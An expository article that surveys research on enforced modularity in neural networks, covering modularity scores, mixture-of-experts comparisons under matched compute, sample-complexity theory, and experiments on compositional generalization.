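# Does enforced modularity help or hurt neural network optimization and generalization?

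## What is enforced modularity, and how can one tell whether it helps?

In enforced modularity, the designer of an artificial neural network divides it into separate parts. The alternative is a monolithic network, which the designer trains as an undivided whole, accepting whatever internal organization appears. Engineers have been interested in dividing networks since early in the field's history, and they have practical reasons to do it. People find a system of parts easier to understand and repair, and a network that runs only some of its parts for each input needs less computation. Whether the division also makes a network learn better is much less settled.

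### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A toy network may have a few thousand parameters, while a large language model may have many billions. They start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first.

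Training adjusts a network's parameters using examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone increased slightly, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and outputs w times its input, and the only example has input 2 and answer 6. At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss (here the squared error) is 16, and its slope is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises w to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Real training repeats such steps many thousands of times, each on a small batch of examples.

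A low loss on the training examples shows only that the network fits them, since a big enough network can memorize the answers. Generalization is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data, and researchers measure it on held-out examples.

### Structure and function

Modularity has no agreed definition, as Sun and Guyon (2023) acknowledge in *Modularity in Deep Learning*. Across fields, the only common element is that a thing can be divided into sub-entities. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, also require the parts to be relatively independent, replicable and composable. For neural networks, a workable definition of a module is a part with its own parameters and limited exchange with the rest of the network. This definition leaves open what the module does. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) criticizes Amer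 and Maul for considering only modules with specialized functions, since a network could also consist of many copies of one general-purpose module.

One can measure two properties. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections form groups, with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. Functional specialization is the degree to which each module does a distinct job, judged by what the module responds to or by what fails when it is removed.

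The usual score for structure is Q. Treat the units as nodes and the connections as links, and propose a division into groups. Counting the links between groups will not do, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, because putting every node into one group leaves no links between groups at all. Q instead takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share expected by chance, if the links were random but every node kept its number of links. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it group by group:

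Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside the group, and d is the sum of the number of links at each of the group's nodes.

Suppose a network has six nodes that form two triangles, with one link between the triangles, for a total of 7 links. Each triangle contains 3 links, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 links, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², so Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. If the two nodes that connect the triangles swap groups, each group has only one internal link, and Q drops to 2/7 − 1/2 ≈ −0.21. If the link between the triangles is removed instead, the original division has a Q of exactly 0.5, the maximum for two groups. For g groups of equal size the maximum is 1 − 1/g, so a Q of 0.5 is the highest possible with two modules but well below the maximum of 0.95 with twenty equal modules.

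Sparsity depends on how many connections a network has, and modularity on where they are. A network can be modular without being sparse: two fully connected halves with no links between them contain half of all possible connections, and they reach the highest modularity score (Q) possible for two groups. A sparse network can also score well without being designed to be modular. Guimerà and colleagues considered random networks of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, or about four links per node. There are so many ways to divide such a network that a search typically finds seven groups with about 36 links inside each, compared with about 8 for an arbitrary division. By their formula, this gives a Q of roughly 0.49.

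McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) proved in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that the highest achievable Q in large random networks is close to 1 when nodes average at most one link each, and that beyond this it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average. Deleting connections from a trained network can therefore raise its Q without creating meaningful groups. The minimum precaution, in their view, is to compare the score with that of a random network of equal density. For example, sparsity alone is not evidence of modules in weight-sparse transformers, which are language models in which most weights are exactly zero.

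A high Q does not establish specialization either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two densely connected modules of 25 units and varied p, the fraction of possible links between the modules that were present. This fixes Q at (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). Each module saw one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or mixed, so each module needed only one bit from the other. The modules specialized weakly even with Q above 0.4. A Q of 0.4 still allows 11% of the possible cross-links, about 70 in each direction, to carry that one bit. In an earlier experiment with modules of 100 units, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures of specialization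 began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49.

Two small modules and one artificial task are weak evidence for a general law, but they are enough to show that function can't be inferred directly from structure. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a plausible reason: signals travel over several links in succession, and structural modularity produces functional modularity only if those longer routes also follow the module boundaries.

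### Four ways to enforce a division

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes two lines of research on modular networks. In one, the designer divides the network into modules, which is called enforced modularity. In the other, researchers look for modules that formed during training without being designed in, which is called emergent modularity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example of emergent modularity from image recognition. Dobs and colleagues trained networks on both faces and objects, and the networks split into one sub-network for each, although nothing in the design separated the two.

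Designers can impose a division on a network in four ways. The most direct is to fix which connections exist in the architecture, as Béna and Goodman did with their two modules. The second is routing, which adds a component called a router to select which modules process a given input. The mixture-of-experts layers in many large language models work this way, with sub-networks called experts as the modules. The third is a penalty, an extra term that raises the loss for undivided solutions, for instance by adding an amount for each connection. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) used an objective of this kind in recurrent networks to lower mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. Finally, designers can supervise the parts directly, assigning each one a task. Sun and Guyon mention a system for reading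 Amharic characters that has one sub-task for the vowel and another for the consonant.

These methods differ in how strictly they enforce modularity. A missing connection stays missing, whereas a penalty only encourages separation. In the mutual-information experiments on a working-memory task, only half the trials reached a robust separation. In those trials, the activity separated within the first 300 training steps, and the connections followed more slowly. Routing ensures that few modules run but doesn't control what they do. Every method also requires additional decisions, usually before training. Amer and Maul list the number of modules, their sizes and the pattern of connections between them, and they add that people seldom understand a problem well enough to know its natural parts.

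Many modular networks, whatever the means of enforcement, share one form. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, write it as a gated sum:

y = p1·y1 + p2·y2 + ... + pM·yM

Each module m of the M modules produces an output ym, and the gate pm, a number between 0 and 1, is that output's weight in the combined output. The gates add up to 1. Suppose one module adds and another multiplies, and the input is (1, 2). Their outputs are 3 and 2. Gates of 1 and 0 give 3, which is correct if the task is addition. Gates of 0.5 and 0.5 give 2.5, which is wrong for both tasks.

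Much then depends on how the gates are set. Mittal and colleagues compared three arrangements on tasks in which a label says which rule applies. In the first, each module computes its own gate from the whole input. In the second, a separate function computes the gates from the label alone. In the third, the ideal case, the label itself switches on the module reserved for that rule. When gates are learned, the network must learn what each module should compute and when to use it at the same time. Training can then collapse, so that a few modules are used for nearly all inputs and the others go unused. Mixture-of-experts designers add load-balancing terms to the loss to prevent this. The gates also determine how much computation is needed, because the computer can skip a module only if its gate is exactly zero, not merely small.

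### What "helps" can mean

Mittal and colleagues compare the sets of functions available to monolithic networks and to these modular networks, and show that a monolithic network with enough capacity can compute anything the modular ones can. Any benefit of modularity must therefore come from which function the network learns, how quickly it learns it, or how many resources the trained network needs.

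That leaves several outcomes, and a network can do well on one but poorly on another. Training speed is the number of steps, or the time, needed to reach a given loss. Final loss is the loss at the end of training, and a quick start is poor evidence about it. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) reproduces training curves of a large image network trained on a short and a long schedule. The short schedule, which cut the step size early, was ahead at first but finished significantly worse.

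Most benchmarks measure another outcome, accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. Compositional generalization is more demanding because the network must handle new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training, such as a red square after red circles and blue squares. A division that matches the real parts of a task could plausibly improve compositional generalization without raising the benchmark score much. The final outcome is performance per unit of compute or memory. A modular network can be more efficient than a monolithic one, even if it learns no better, because most of its modules can stay inactive.

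### Matching the competitors

Each of these outcomes has to be compared with that of a monolithic network of the same size, but size can be measured in more than one way. In the digit experiment, for example, test accuracy rose as Béna and Goodman added links between the modules. Each link also added a parameter, so the improvement could come from the extra parameters rather than from the reduced modularity.

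The problem gets much worse when modules switch on and off. A network's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, while its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given input. A dense model uses all its parameters for every input ("dense" here does not refer to densely linked groups). Processing one token, a word or piece of a word, takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token, so training compute is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

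The figures below are invented. The modular network has eight modules of 10 million parameters and uses two for each token.

| Network | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Relative training compute | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 80 million | 20 million | 1,000 million | 1 | 2.80 |
| Small dense | 20 million | 20 million | 1,000 million | 1 | 3.00 |
| Large dense | 80 million | 80 million | 1,000 million | 4 | 2.60 |
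| Large dense, short training | 80 million | 80 million | 250 million | 1 | 2.90 |

The modular network beats a dense model with the same number of active parameters, 2.80 to 3.00 (lower is better). It loses to a larger dense model with the same total parameters and training data, but that model used four times as much compute. When total parameters and training compute are both equal, the modular network wins again, but it has been trained on four times as much text. This last comparison would seem fair to someone with plenty of text and little compute, but not to someone who has run out of text.

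In real experiments, too, whether modularity appears to help depends on the baseline. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models and scored them by perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better. Their mixture-of-experts model reached 33.93, compared with 34.49 for a dense model with equal active compute and 29.36 for a dense model with equal total parameters. The larger dense model used about 93 times as much computation in the layers that differed. The modular model's narrow win over the smaller dense model is uncertain, because two more runs of the same modular design scored 34.35 and 34.37, so much of the gap is within the variation between runs. Dehghani and colleagues found a similar reversal for the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts language model, which looked poor per parameter but very good per arithmetic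 operation.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang, et al., 2025) makes the strictest comparison, holding total parameters and training compute equal. At about 2 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model with 20% of its parameters active beat its dense counterpart by a small margin, 0.0064 bits per character, but needed 4.6 times as much data. In models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the study also equalized the data by training the modular models on repeated passes over a smaller dataset. They kept their lead in validation loss, but their knowledge suffered. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 32.92 to 24.57, about what guessing would score.

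Memory should be reported separately from compute. Extra experts add hardly any compute, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes, but the machine has to store all of them and may have to read most of them. Suppose a model has 64 experts and uses 8 per token. By the formula in *Inference economics of language models*, a batch of 32 tokens, each routed separately, uses about 63 experts on average. The model still does less arithmetic than if every token used all 64 experts, but it saves almost no memory traffic.

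Even if a mixture-of-experts model beat a dense model with the same compute, that would not show that modularity caused the improvement. The mixture-of-experts model also stores extra parameters that it leaves idle for any given input, and these could help regardless of whether inputs are assigned to modules in a meaningful way. A control that keeps the modules but scrambles the assignment can separate the two effects. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran such a control, sending tokens to experts by a fixed rule based on position, regardless of content. Perplexity rose to 36.04, worse than the 34.49 of the dense model with the same active compute. This was a single run of a small model, but it suggests that, at that scale, the extra parameters did not help on their own and meaningful assignment contributed to the gain.

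## Why should a modular network need less data?

Take a function of six inputs, each with ten possible values. It has 10⁶, or one million, cases, and a learner who knows nothing else about the function has to see all of them. Now suppose the function is a sum of three smaller functions of two inputs each:

f(x1, ..., x6) = g1(x1, x2) + g2(x3, x4) + g3(x5, x6)

Each small function has 100 cases, so three tables with 300 entries in total describe f completely. A learner who knows the pairing needs only 298 well-chosen examples: a starting case, 99 that change only the first pair of inputs, 99 that change only the second and 99 that change only the third. The other 999,702 answers follow by addition. The learner needs 298 examples rather than 300 because constants can move between the tables without changing f, for example by adding 5 to every entry of g1 and subtracting 5 from every entry of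 g2. With 20 inputs in ten pairs, the full table would have 10²⁰ cases, while the small tables would have 1,000 entries in total.

A network that has one module per pair and adds up the modules' outputs can represent only sums of this kind, so it needs only enough data to identify the right sum. A monolithic network can represent these sums and many other functions that agree with them on the training examples. How much data it needs depends on which of those functions it learns, which is much harder to calculate.

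### From counting to formulas

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tried to calculate the sample complexity of a task, which is the number of training examples a network needs to reach a given test loss. Real networks are too complicated for an exact formula, so they analyzed a model that is linear in its parameters. Such a model outputs a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. For instance, the function w1·x² + w2·sin(x) is curved in x but linear in w1 and w2. Training changes only the weights in this model, whereas in a real network it also changes the features.

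The target in this model is also a weighted sum, of infinitely many features, and the network can use only the first p. Its loss therefore depends on how much of the target lies beyond those p features. For a target with m inputs, Boopathy and colleagues assume that this share is

(p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m)

where Ω is a constant, which they later fitted at 1.57. With p = 1,000, the network misses about 6% of a two-input target and 89% of a nine-input one.

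In the modular version, the network and the target are both sums of modules:

y = (1/√K) · [ y1(U1·x) + y2(U2·x) + ... + yK(UK·x) ]

Each U is a projection that condenses the m inputs into b numbers. With b = 1, it might be the weighted sum 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2. A module receives only its b numbers, so the same derivation applies with b in place of m. For b = 1 and p = 1,000, the network misses about 1.2% of the target, whether the task has two inputs or nine. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the sample complexity of monolithic networks grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while that of matching modular networks does not depend on it.

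The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Boopathy and colleagues assumed the exponential growth when they chose how the target spreads over the features. Earlier work gave them a reason, having found that the number of free parameters a general function needs grows exponentially with its number of inputs, but the theorem does not derive this growth from training. The two theorems also don't compare networks on the same task, because the monolithic theorem concerns a general function of m inputs and the modular theorem concerns a sum of simple functions. The more interesting question is whether a monolithic network needs exponentially many examples to learn a sum of simple functions, and answering it requires looking at the experiments.

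The independence from dimension also has a condition. The proof requires more training answers than parameters p, and p must exceed m times b, the number of entries in one projection. The number of examples therefore still has to grow in proportion to m, though this is far better than exponential growth. The proportional growth makes sense because it takes m numbers to specify a direction among m inputs.

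### The experiments, and the extra step they needed

Boopathy and colleagues first tested targets with as many parts as inputs, from two to nine, where each part was a sum of sine waves along one random direction in the input space. They trained networks of nine sizes and searched for the smallest training set that brought the test loss below a threshold. The modular networks matched the form of the targets exactly, with each module receiving a single number. But when trained in the ordinary way from random weights, they needed more data than the monolithic networks. Gradient descent apparently failed to find the right directions, which fits the finding of Mittal and colleagues that learned modules often fall short of what their architecture allows.

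Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training, to give each module a good starting direction. It scores a candidate projection by how large the weights must be to fit the training answers through it:

score = yᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of answers, and K is a table of how similar each pair of examples looks after the projection. Take two examples with similarity 0.9. If their answers are 1 and −1, the score is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, because only a very steep function could separate them. If both answers are 1, the score is 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05. Gradient descent on this score moves the projection toward directions in which similar-looking examples have similar answers. The search was repeated from a different random start for each module, and then the whole network was trained as usual.

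With this step, the modular networks needed less data than either competitor, and in the higher dimensions they did nearly as well as networks that received the true directions. Their need for data still grew with dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to optimization difficulty. The threshold, a loss of 1.5, was also lenient. The average square of the target is half the number of sine waves per part, regardless of the number of parts. If the targets had three waves per part, as in the paper's illustration, a network that always output zero would also have scored 1.5. The experiment would then have measured mainly how much data a network needs before overfitting no longer makes it worse than always outputting zero.

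In a second version of the task, each part depended on the distance from a point instead of on a direction. A third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each input joined several photographs into one long list of numbers, and the network had to classify each photograph.

| Task | Monolithic | Modular, random start | Modular, special start |
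|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based sine waves, 5 inputs, 1,000 examples (test loss) | 1.302 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| Six photographs (accuracy) | 42.92% | 45.66% | 50.49% |
| Six photographs, new class combinations only (accuracy) | 42.56% | 45.26% | 49.90% |

On these tasks, even the ordinary modular networks beat the monolithic ones. But the photograph result has a large confound. All 32 modules shared the same weights after the projection, so the design also assumed that every part of the task is the same job, and each photograph could train the same classifier. The monolithic network had no such assumption built in. It was also much smaller at the input. From the dimensions in the paper, the 32 projections held about 302 million weights for six photographs, compared with 9.4 million in the monolithic network's first layer.

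The last row is meant to test compositional generalization. With a million training examples and a million possible class combinations, roughly 63% of the combinations in the ordinary test would have appeared in training by chance, compared with none in the last row. Yet the monolithic network lost only 0.36 percentage points, so new combinations were hardly a problem for it. It was worse at recognizing the photographs. The advantage of the special start vanished when Boopathy and colleagues added strong noise to the training images (34.67% against 34.71% for a random start).

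### A small problem inside a larger one

In these experiments, there was only one kind of solution for the monolithic network to learn. Real data often allow several, and some generalize better than others. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation in networks simple enough to analyze exactly.

Their main example has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. Three inputs give these features as 1 or −1. Eight more inputs are labels, exactly one of which is on for each object. Some outputs depend on the features, and others identify the individual object. Jarvis and colleagues call the features compositional and the labels non-compositional. The networks are linear, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them.

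The number of examples such a network needs depends on the rank of the data, which is the largest number of examples that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With the features alone, the object (1, −1, −1) equals (1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1) − (1, 1, 1), so a linear network that is right about those three objects must be right about the fourth. Any three independent objects determine the rest in this way, so the rank is 3. When the labels are included, no object is a weighted sum of the others, because each has an input that is on for it alone. The rank of the whole mapping is then 8, so the network has to see all eight objects.

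Three objects are enough for the compositional part only if no two of them are opposites. The eight objects form four pairs of opposites, such as (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and the second member of a pair adds nothing new. There are 4 ways to choose three of the four pairs and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose one member of each, which gives 32 suitable sets. Since there are 56 possible sets of three, a random set is suitable 57% of the time. Four objects fail only if they form two complete pairs, which happens in 6 of the 70 possible sets, so a random set of four is suitable 91% of the time. Five objects always suffice because they must come from at least three pairs. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features make 1,024 objects, of which ten suitable ones are enough.

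So a network that treated the features separately could usually generalize from half the objects. Jarvis and colleagues proved that a monolithic linear network never fully separates them. Such a network learns through modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs and grows at its own rate. Whenever the input for "large" is on, the label of one of the four large objects is on too. The feature and these labels therefore share a mode, and as the network learns to use the feature, it also learns to use the labels. This holds for every dataset in the family they studied, and four alternatives to gradient descent gave the same result in simulation.

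Labels can hurt generalization, as a small example shows. Suppose the network trains on (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), each with its own label, to output the first feature. From very small starting weights, gradient descent reaches weights of 0.7 on the first feature and 0.1 on each of the others. The weights on the labels make up the difference, so the output for all three objects is exactly 1. For the new object (1, −1, −1), whose label was never on during training, the output is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5 instead of 1. A module with access only to the features would output exactly 1.

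The error is a matter of degree and shrinks with more data. After training on all eight objects, the weight on the correct feature is 8/9. Jarvis and colleagues use a strict standard, under which a network that is influenced at all by the labels has not learned the systematic mapping, which runs from features to feature outputs alone.

They then tried two divisions. In the first, separate modules produced the feature outputs and the label outputs, but both modules saw all the inputs. This removed some of the interference, but the labels still influenced the feature outputs. In the second, one module connected only features to features and the other only labels to labels. Only this network learned the systematic mapping. When Jarvis and colleagues moved even one set of label outputs into the feature module, the network behaved like the monolithic one again. The benefit therefore depends mostly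 on someone sorting the inputs and outputs into the right groups, and Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could learn to do that.

To see whether the result holds beyond linear networks, they trained image networks on three handwritten digits side by side, forming a number from 0 to 999. Each network had to identify the separate digits, with 30 outputs, and the full number, with 1,000 outputs. One network shared all its layers between the two tasks. The other had a branch for each task, with half as many filters per branch. Over ten runs, the branch for separate digits reached almost zero error on both training and test images. In the shared network, the digit error on training images could not converge until the error on full numbers had fallen, and the digit error on test images ended much higher.

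The training error of the whole-number branch stalled at about 40% of its initial value however long the branch trained, whereas the shared network learned to fit those answers. Neither network could identify whole numbers in the test images. The experiment is good evidence that memorizing in one part of a network can spoil generalization in another. It is weaker evidence that digits need a modular network, because the digit branch is in effect a small monolithic network trained on digits alone. Leaving out the 1,000 whole-number outputs might have worked just as well.

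### Linearity, addition and a known division

Both theories use linearity to make training tractable. Jarvis and colleagues let the network learn its own features but allow only linear functions of the input, while Boopathy and colleagues allow nonlinear functions but fix the features in advance. Fixing the features is the more serious simplification here. According to *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), many practitioners would explain the success of deep learning by the ability of networks to find low-dimensional representations during training, which a model with fixed features cannot do.

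A monolithic network that finds the few input directions that matter doesn't need extra data to cover all the others. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen when the target depends on d inputs only through a small, fixed number of hidden directions. An ordinary two-layer network, with no modules and no hint about the directions, learns such a target from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, and no method could do much better.

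In the proof, each hidden unit at first turns toward the directions in which the answers vary most. Stopping this stage too early leaves noise from the limited sample, while running it too long lines up all the units with the single strongest direction, and the network loses the rest. The designer has to stop between these points before training the output layer.

This result does not contradict the sine-wave experiments. Zhang and colleagues assume a polynomial target of fixed degree, normally distributed inputs, and a number of directions that stays the same as d grows. In the sine-wave task, the number of directions grew with the number of inputs. But the theorem does rule out the simple argument that a monolithic network needs exponentially many examples just because a task has many inputs.

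Boopathy and colleagues' theorems also cover only modules whose outputs are summed, though they expect similar results for networks with routers. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) analyzes a gate that chooses among modules. It guarantees an advantage over a monolithic model whenever the worst module's error on its own task is smaller than the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the tasks, which measures how easily their data can be told apart. For two equally common tasks, this divergence ranges from zero, when the data look the same, to one bit, when they never overlap. The guarantee therefore applies when the tasks are clearly distinct and is lost when their data are too similar.

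Other tasks combine their parts in a chain. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) gives an example in which the task is to take the XOR of two binary inputs and then the XOR of that result with a third. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Training covers six of the eight cases and leaves out 100 and 110. Li built a network with the same two steps as the task and also penalized the first step for passing on more information than necessary. In 25 runs, this network always answered both missing cases correctly, while a monolithic network always got them wrong.

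Without the penalty, the network with the correct two-step division also got both cases wrong. Its first module can send a different signal for each of its four possible inputs. If it does, the second module is never trained on the signal for "10" with a third input of 0, so its training doesn't determine the answer. If the first module sends the same signal for "10" and "01", the second module has already been trained on that combination, because 010 was a training case. The penalty pushes the first module to use the same signal for both.

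Under Li's general theorem, which a computer has checked, compositional generalization is provable if and only if the network's steps match those of the task and each step passes on all the information needed and no more. The "only if" half assumes that a guarantee requires every module to have seen all its test inputs in training. A network that fails the condition may therefore still generalize, but this isn't guaranteed.

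All of these savings depend on knowing the right division. In the opening example, a learner who knows only that some pairing exists needs little extra data to find it. Six inputs can form three pairs in only 15 ways, and a wrong pairing has no more free entries than the right one, so it would generally fail to fit a sample of, say, a thousand cases. But checking every pairing soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because 20 inputs can form pairs in about 655 million ways.

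Learning is harder for a network whose design does not assume that inputs and outputs are paired. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tested such a network on a task with D inputs and D outputs, where each output depended on just one input. A penalty on strong activity feeding into strong connections encouraged the network to separate the D channels. It did so with enough data, but the amount required grew exponentially with D.

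The proposed explanation is that a fully flexible learner must learn from data that each channel's output does not depend on the other channels' inputs. This requires comparing examples that lie close together, and the number of examples needed to cover a space densely grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If one channel alone takes 10 examples, four channels take on the order of 4 × 10⁴. A learner that knows the division could treat the channels as four separate problems and use the same 10 examples for all of them.

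In these results, the saving in data comes mostly from knowing how the task divides, and much less from the modules themselves. A designer who knows the division can enormously reduce the data a network needs. A network that has to discover the division may still need that data, unless the task has some further regularity, such as the few hidden directions in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. One can also acquire knowledge of the division once and reuse it, as Qian and colleagues suggest evolution did for the brain.

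For most real tasks, nobody can say what the parts are or how many inputs each one needs. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognize the color red. If many of the red objects in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to detect the Ferrari logo instead. This would do no harm in a task that involves only Ferraris, so the right way to divide a task into modules depends on what the network will later have to do.

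Real tasks probably also divide only approximately. Suppose the function at the start of this section had an extra term that depended on all six inputs at once and made up 5% of its variation. The three-module network would still learn the other 95% from a few hundred examples, but no amount of data would bring its error below 5%. A monolithic network would do much worse with little data but could overtake it with enough. The theorems give no way to calculate how much data that would take for a task like translation or image recognition, or whether today's training sets are already large enough.

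## What happens when the modules fit the task, and when they do not?

Nobody knows the right way to divide most real tasks into parts, so researchers measure the value of the right division on artificial tasks. They choose the parts, combine them into examples and decide how much of the division to reveal to the network. They can then compare a network whose modules match the parts with one whose modules don't, and with one that has to find its modules during training.

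### Learning which module to use

In 2022, Mittal and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with about 20,000 trained networks. In their simplest task, each example contains two random numbers and a label that names a rule. Each rule multiplies the two numbers by its own pair of coefficients and adds the results. If rule 1 is 0.5·x1 + 2·x2 and rule 2 is −x1 + 0.3·x2, the input (1, 2) gives 4.5 under rule 1 and −0.4 under rule 2. Other tasks use sequences. In one, the network must search the sequence for items similar to the current one, and the rule determines what counts as similar. In another, the rule determines how a running state changes at each step.

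Mittal and colleagues trained a monolithic network and their three gated designs on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The gated designs were modules that compute their own gates, gates computed from the label alone, and the ideal case with a module reserved for each rule. All four designs had roughly the same number of parameters. For each kind of task, they trained 5,000 networks, covering every combination of the four designs, five numbers of rules, five network sizes, two kinds of answer (a number or only its sign), five random sets of rules, and five random starts.

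The ideal network performed best most often and learned fastest. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Modules that computed their own gates outperformed the monolithic network in most cases, but usually by a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better.

To explain the gap between learned and ideal modules, Mittal and colleagues measured how the modules shared the work. Suppose a task has four equally common rules and the network has four modules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles the other two, and module 3 never runs. One measure of collapse looks only at the least-used module:

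collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

R is the number of rules, which equals the number of modules. The idle module makes the score 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible. If every module did a quarter of the work, the score would be 0. A companion measure accounts for the under-use of all the modules.

Even use of the modules is not enough, since random gates would also spread the work evenly. Mittal and colleagues therefore added three measures of specialization. One is the distance between the actual gates and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Another varies how often each rule occurs and checks whether the use of the modules varies with it. The last is based on mutual information:

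1 − I(module; rule) / log R

In the example, the rule always determines the module, and the modules' shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 carry 1.5 bits of information. The four rules carry 2 bits, so the score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Perfect specialization scores 0 and random gates score 1.

Learned gates specialized better than random ones but far less than the ideal, and both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Computing the gates from the label alone helped only somewhat, even though the label contains everything the gates need. The network only had to learn a one-to-one assignment, but gradient descent still often failed to find it.

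It is less obvious why the monolithic networks kept up. According to the 1991 paper that introduced mixtures of experts, a single network trained on different subtasks would suffer from strong interference. But in *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) proved that an ordinary two-layer network can learn many unrelated tasks together if each has a clearly distinct code. The network needs at most the total data the tasks would need separately, multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of tasks. Their proof treats a very wide network as roughly a model with fixed features, so it probably understates what real networks can do.

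The form of the code matters, however. If the network has to find the task by following h yes-or-no branches, with d code bits to choose from, the data needed grows roughly as d^h, and Agarwala and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. With ten bits, d^h is 1,000 for three branches (eight tasks) and ten billion for ten branches (1,024 tasks). A designer who sorted the examples by task beforehand would avoid this penalty. The labels in Mittal and colleagues' experiment were of the easy kind, which may partly explain why the monolithic networks lost by so little.

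### Using the same module twice

Each rule in those tasks needed its own module. Many tasks instead repeat the same operation, and a designer who knows this can use one module in several places. Consider a function that applies the same small function g three times:

f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = g(g(x1, x2), g(x3, x4))

If every value is a digit from 0 to 9, a full table for f has 10,000 entries. Knowing how f splits into modules, but not that the modules are identical, reduces this to three tables of 100 entries each. Knowing that they are identical as well leaves a single table of 100 entries, which every training example uses three times. Sparsity alone helps less, because having fewer weights to fit is of little use unless the remaining connections follow the pairs.

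Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, varied how much of this knowledge they built into their networks. These ranged from monolithic dense networks, which have no built-in knowledge of the task, to hierarchies of modules with shared weights, which combine sparsity, division and reuse. Reuse significantly improved learning efficiency and generalization. Patil and colleagues also credit reuse for the strong results of modular networks when data was scarce, because it made the modules more specialized and removed redundant copies.

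This casts some doubt on experiments that introduce division and weight sharing together, such as Boopathy and colleagues' photograph task. Much of the gain there may have come from the shared weights, which a designer could use without further division.

### Connecting the modules

Modules also have to pass their results to the right places. Neural module networks are convenient for studying this because they assemble a new network for each question from a shared set of modules. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach et al., 2015) introduced the design for answering questions about images. A program selects and connects the modules based on the question's grammar.

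*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such networks can handle new combinations. Each image contained five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asked whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. With 36 possible objects, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first-named object with only one other object, so training covered just 144 questions and the test used the other 4,896. The training set still had a million examples, so the networks saw these few combinations in many images.

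The successful network had three modules in a tree. One received the image and the name of the first object, another received the image and the name of the second, and the last combined their outputs according to the relation. This network answered nearly all the new questions correctly. Two general-purpose networks did worse: FiLM, in which the question adjusts the processing of the image, answered 34.7% of them incorrectly, and MAC answered 13.7% incorrectly. Both could learn the task when training covered all the questions.

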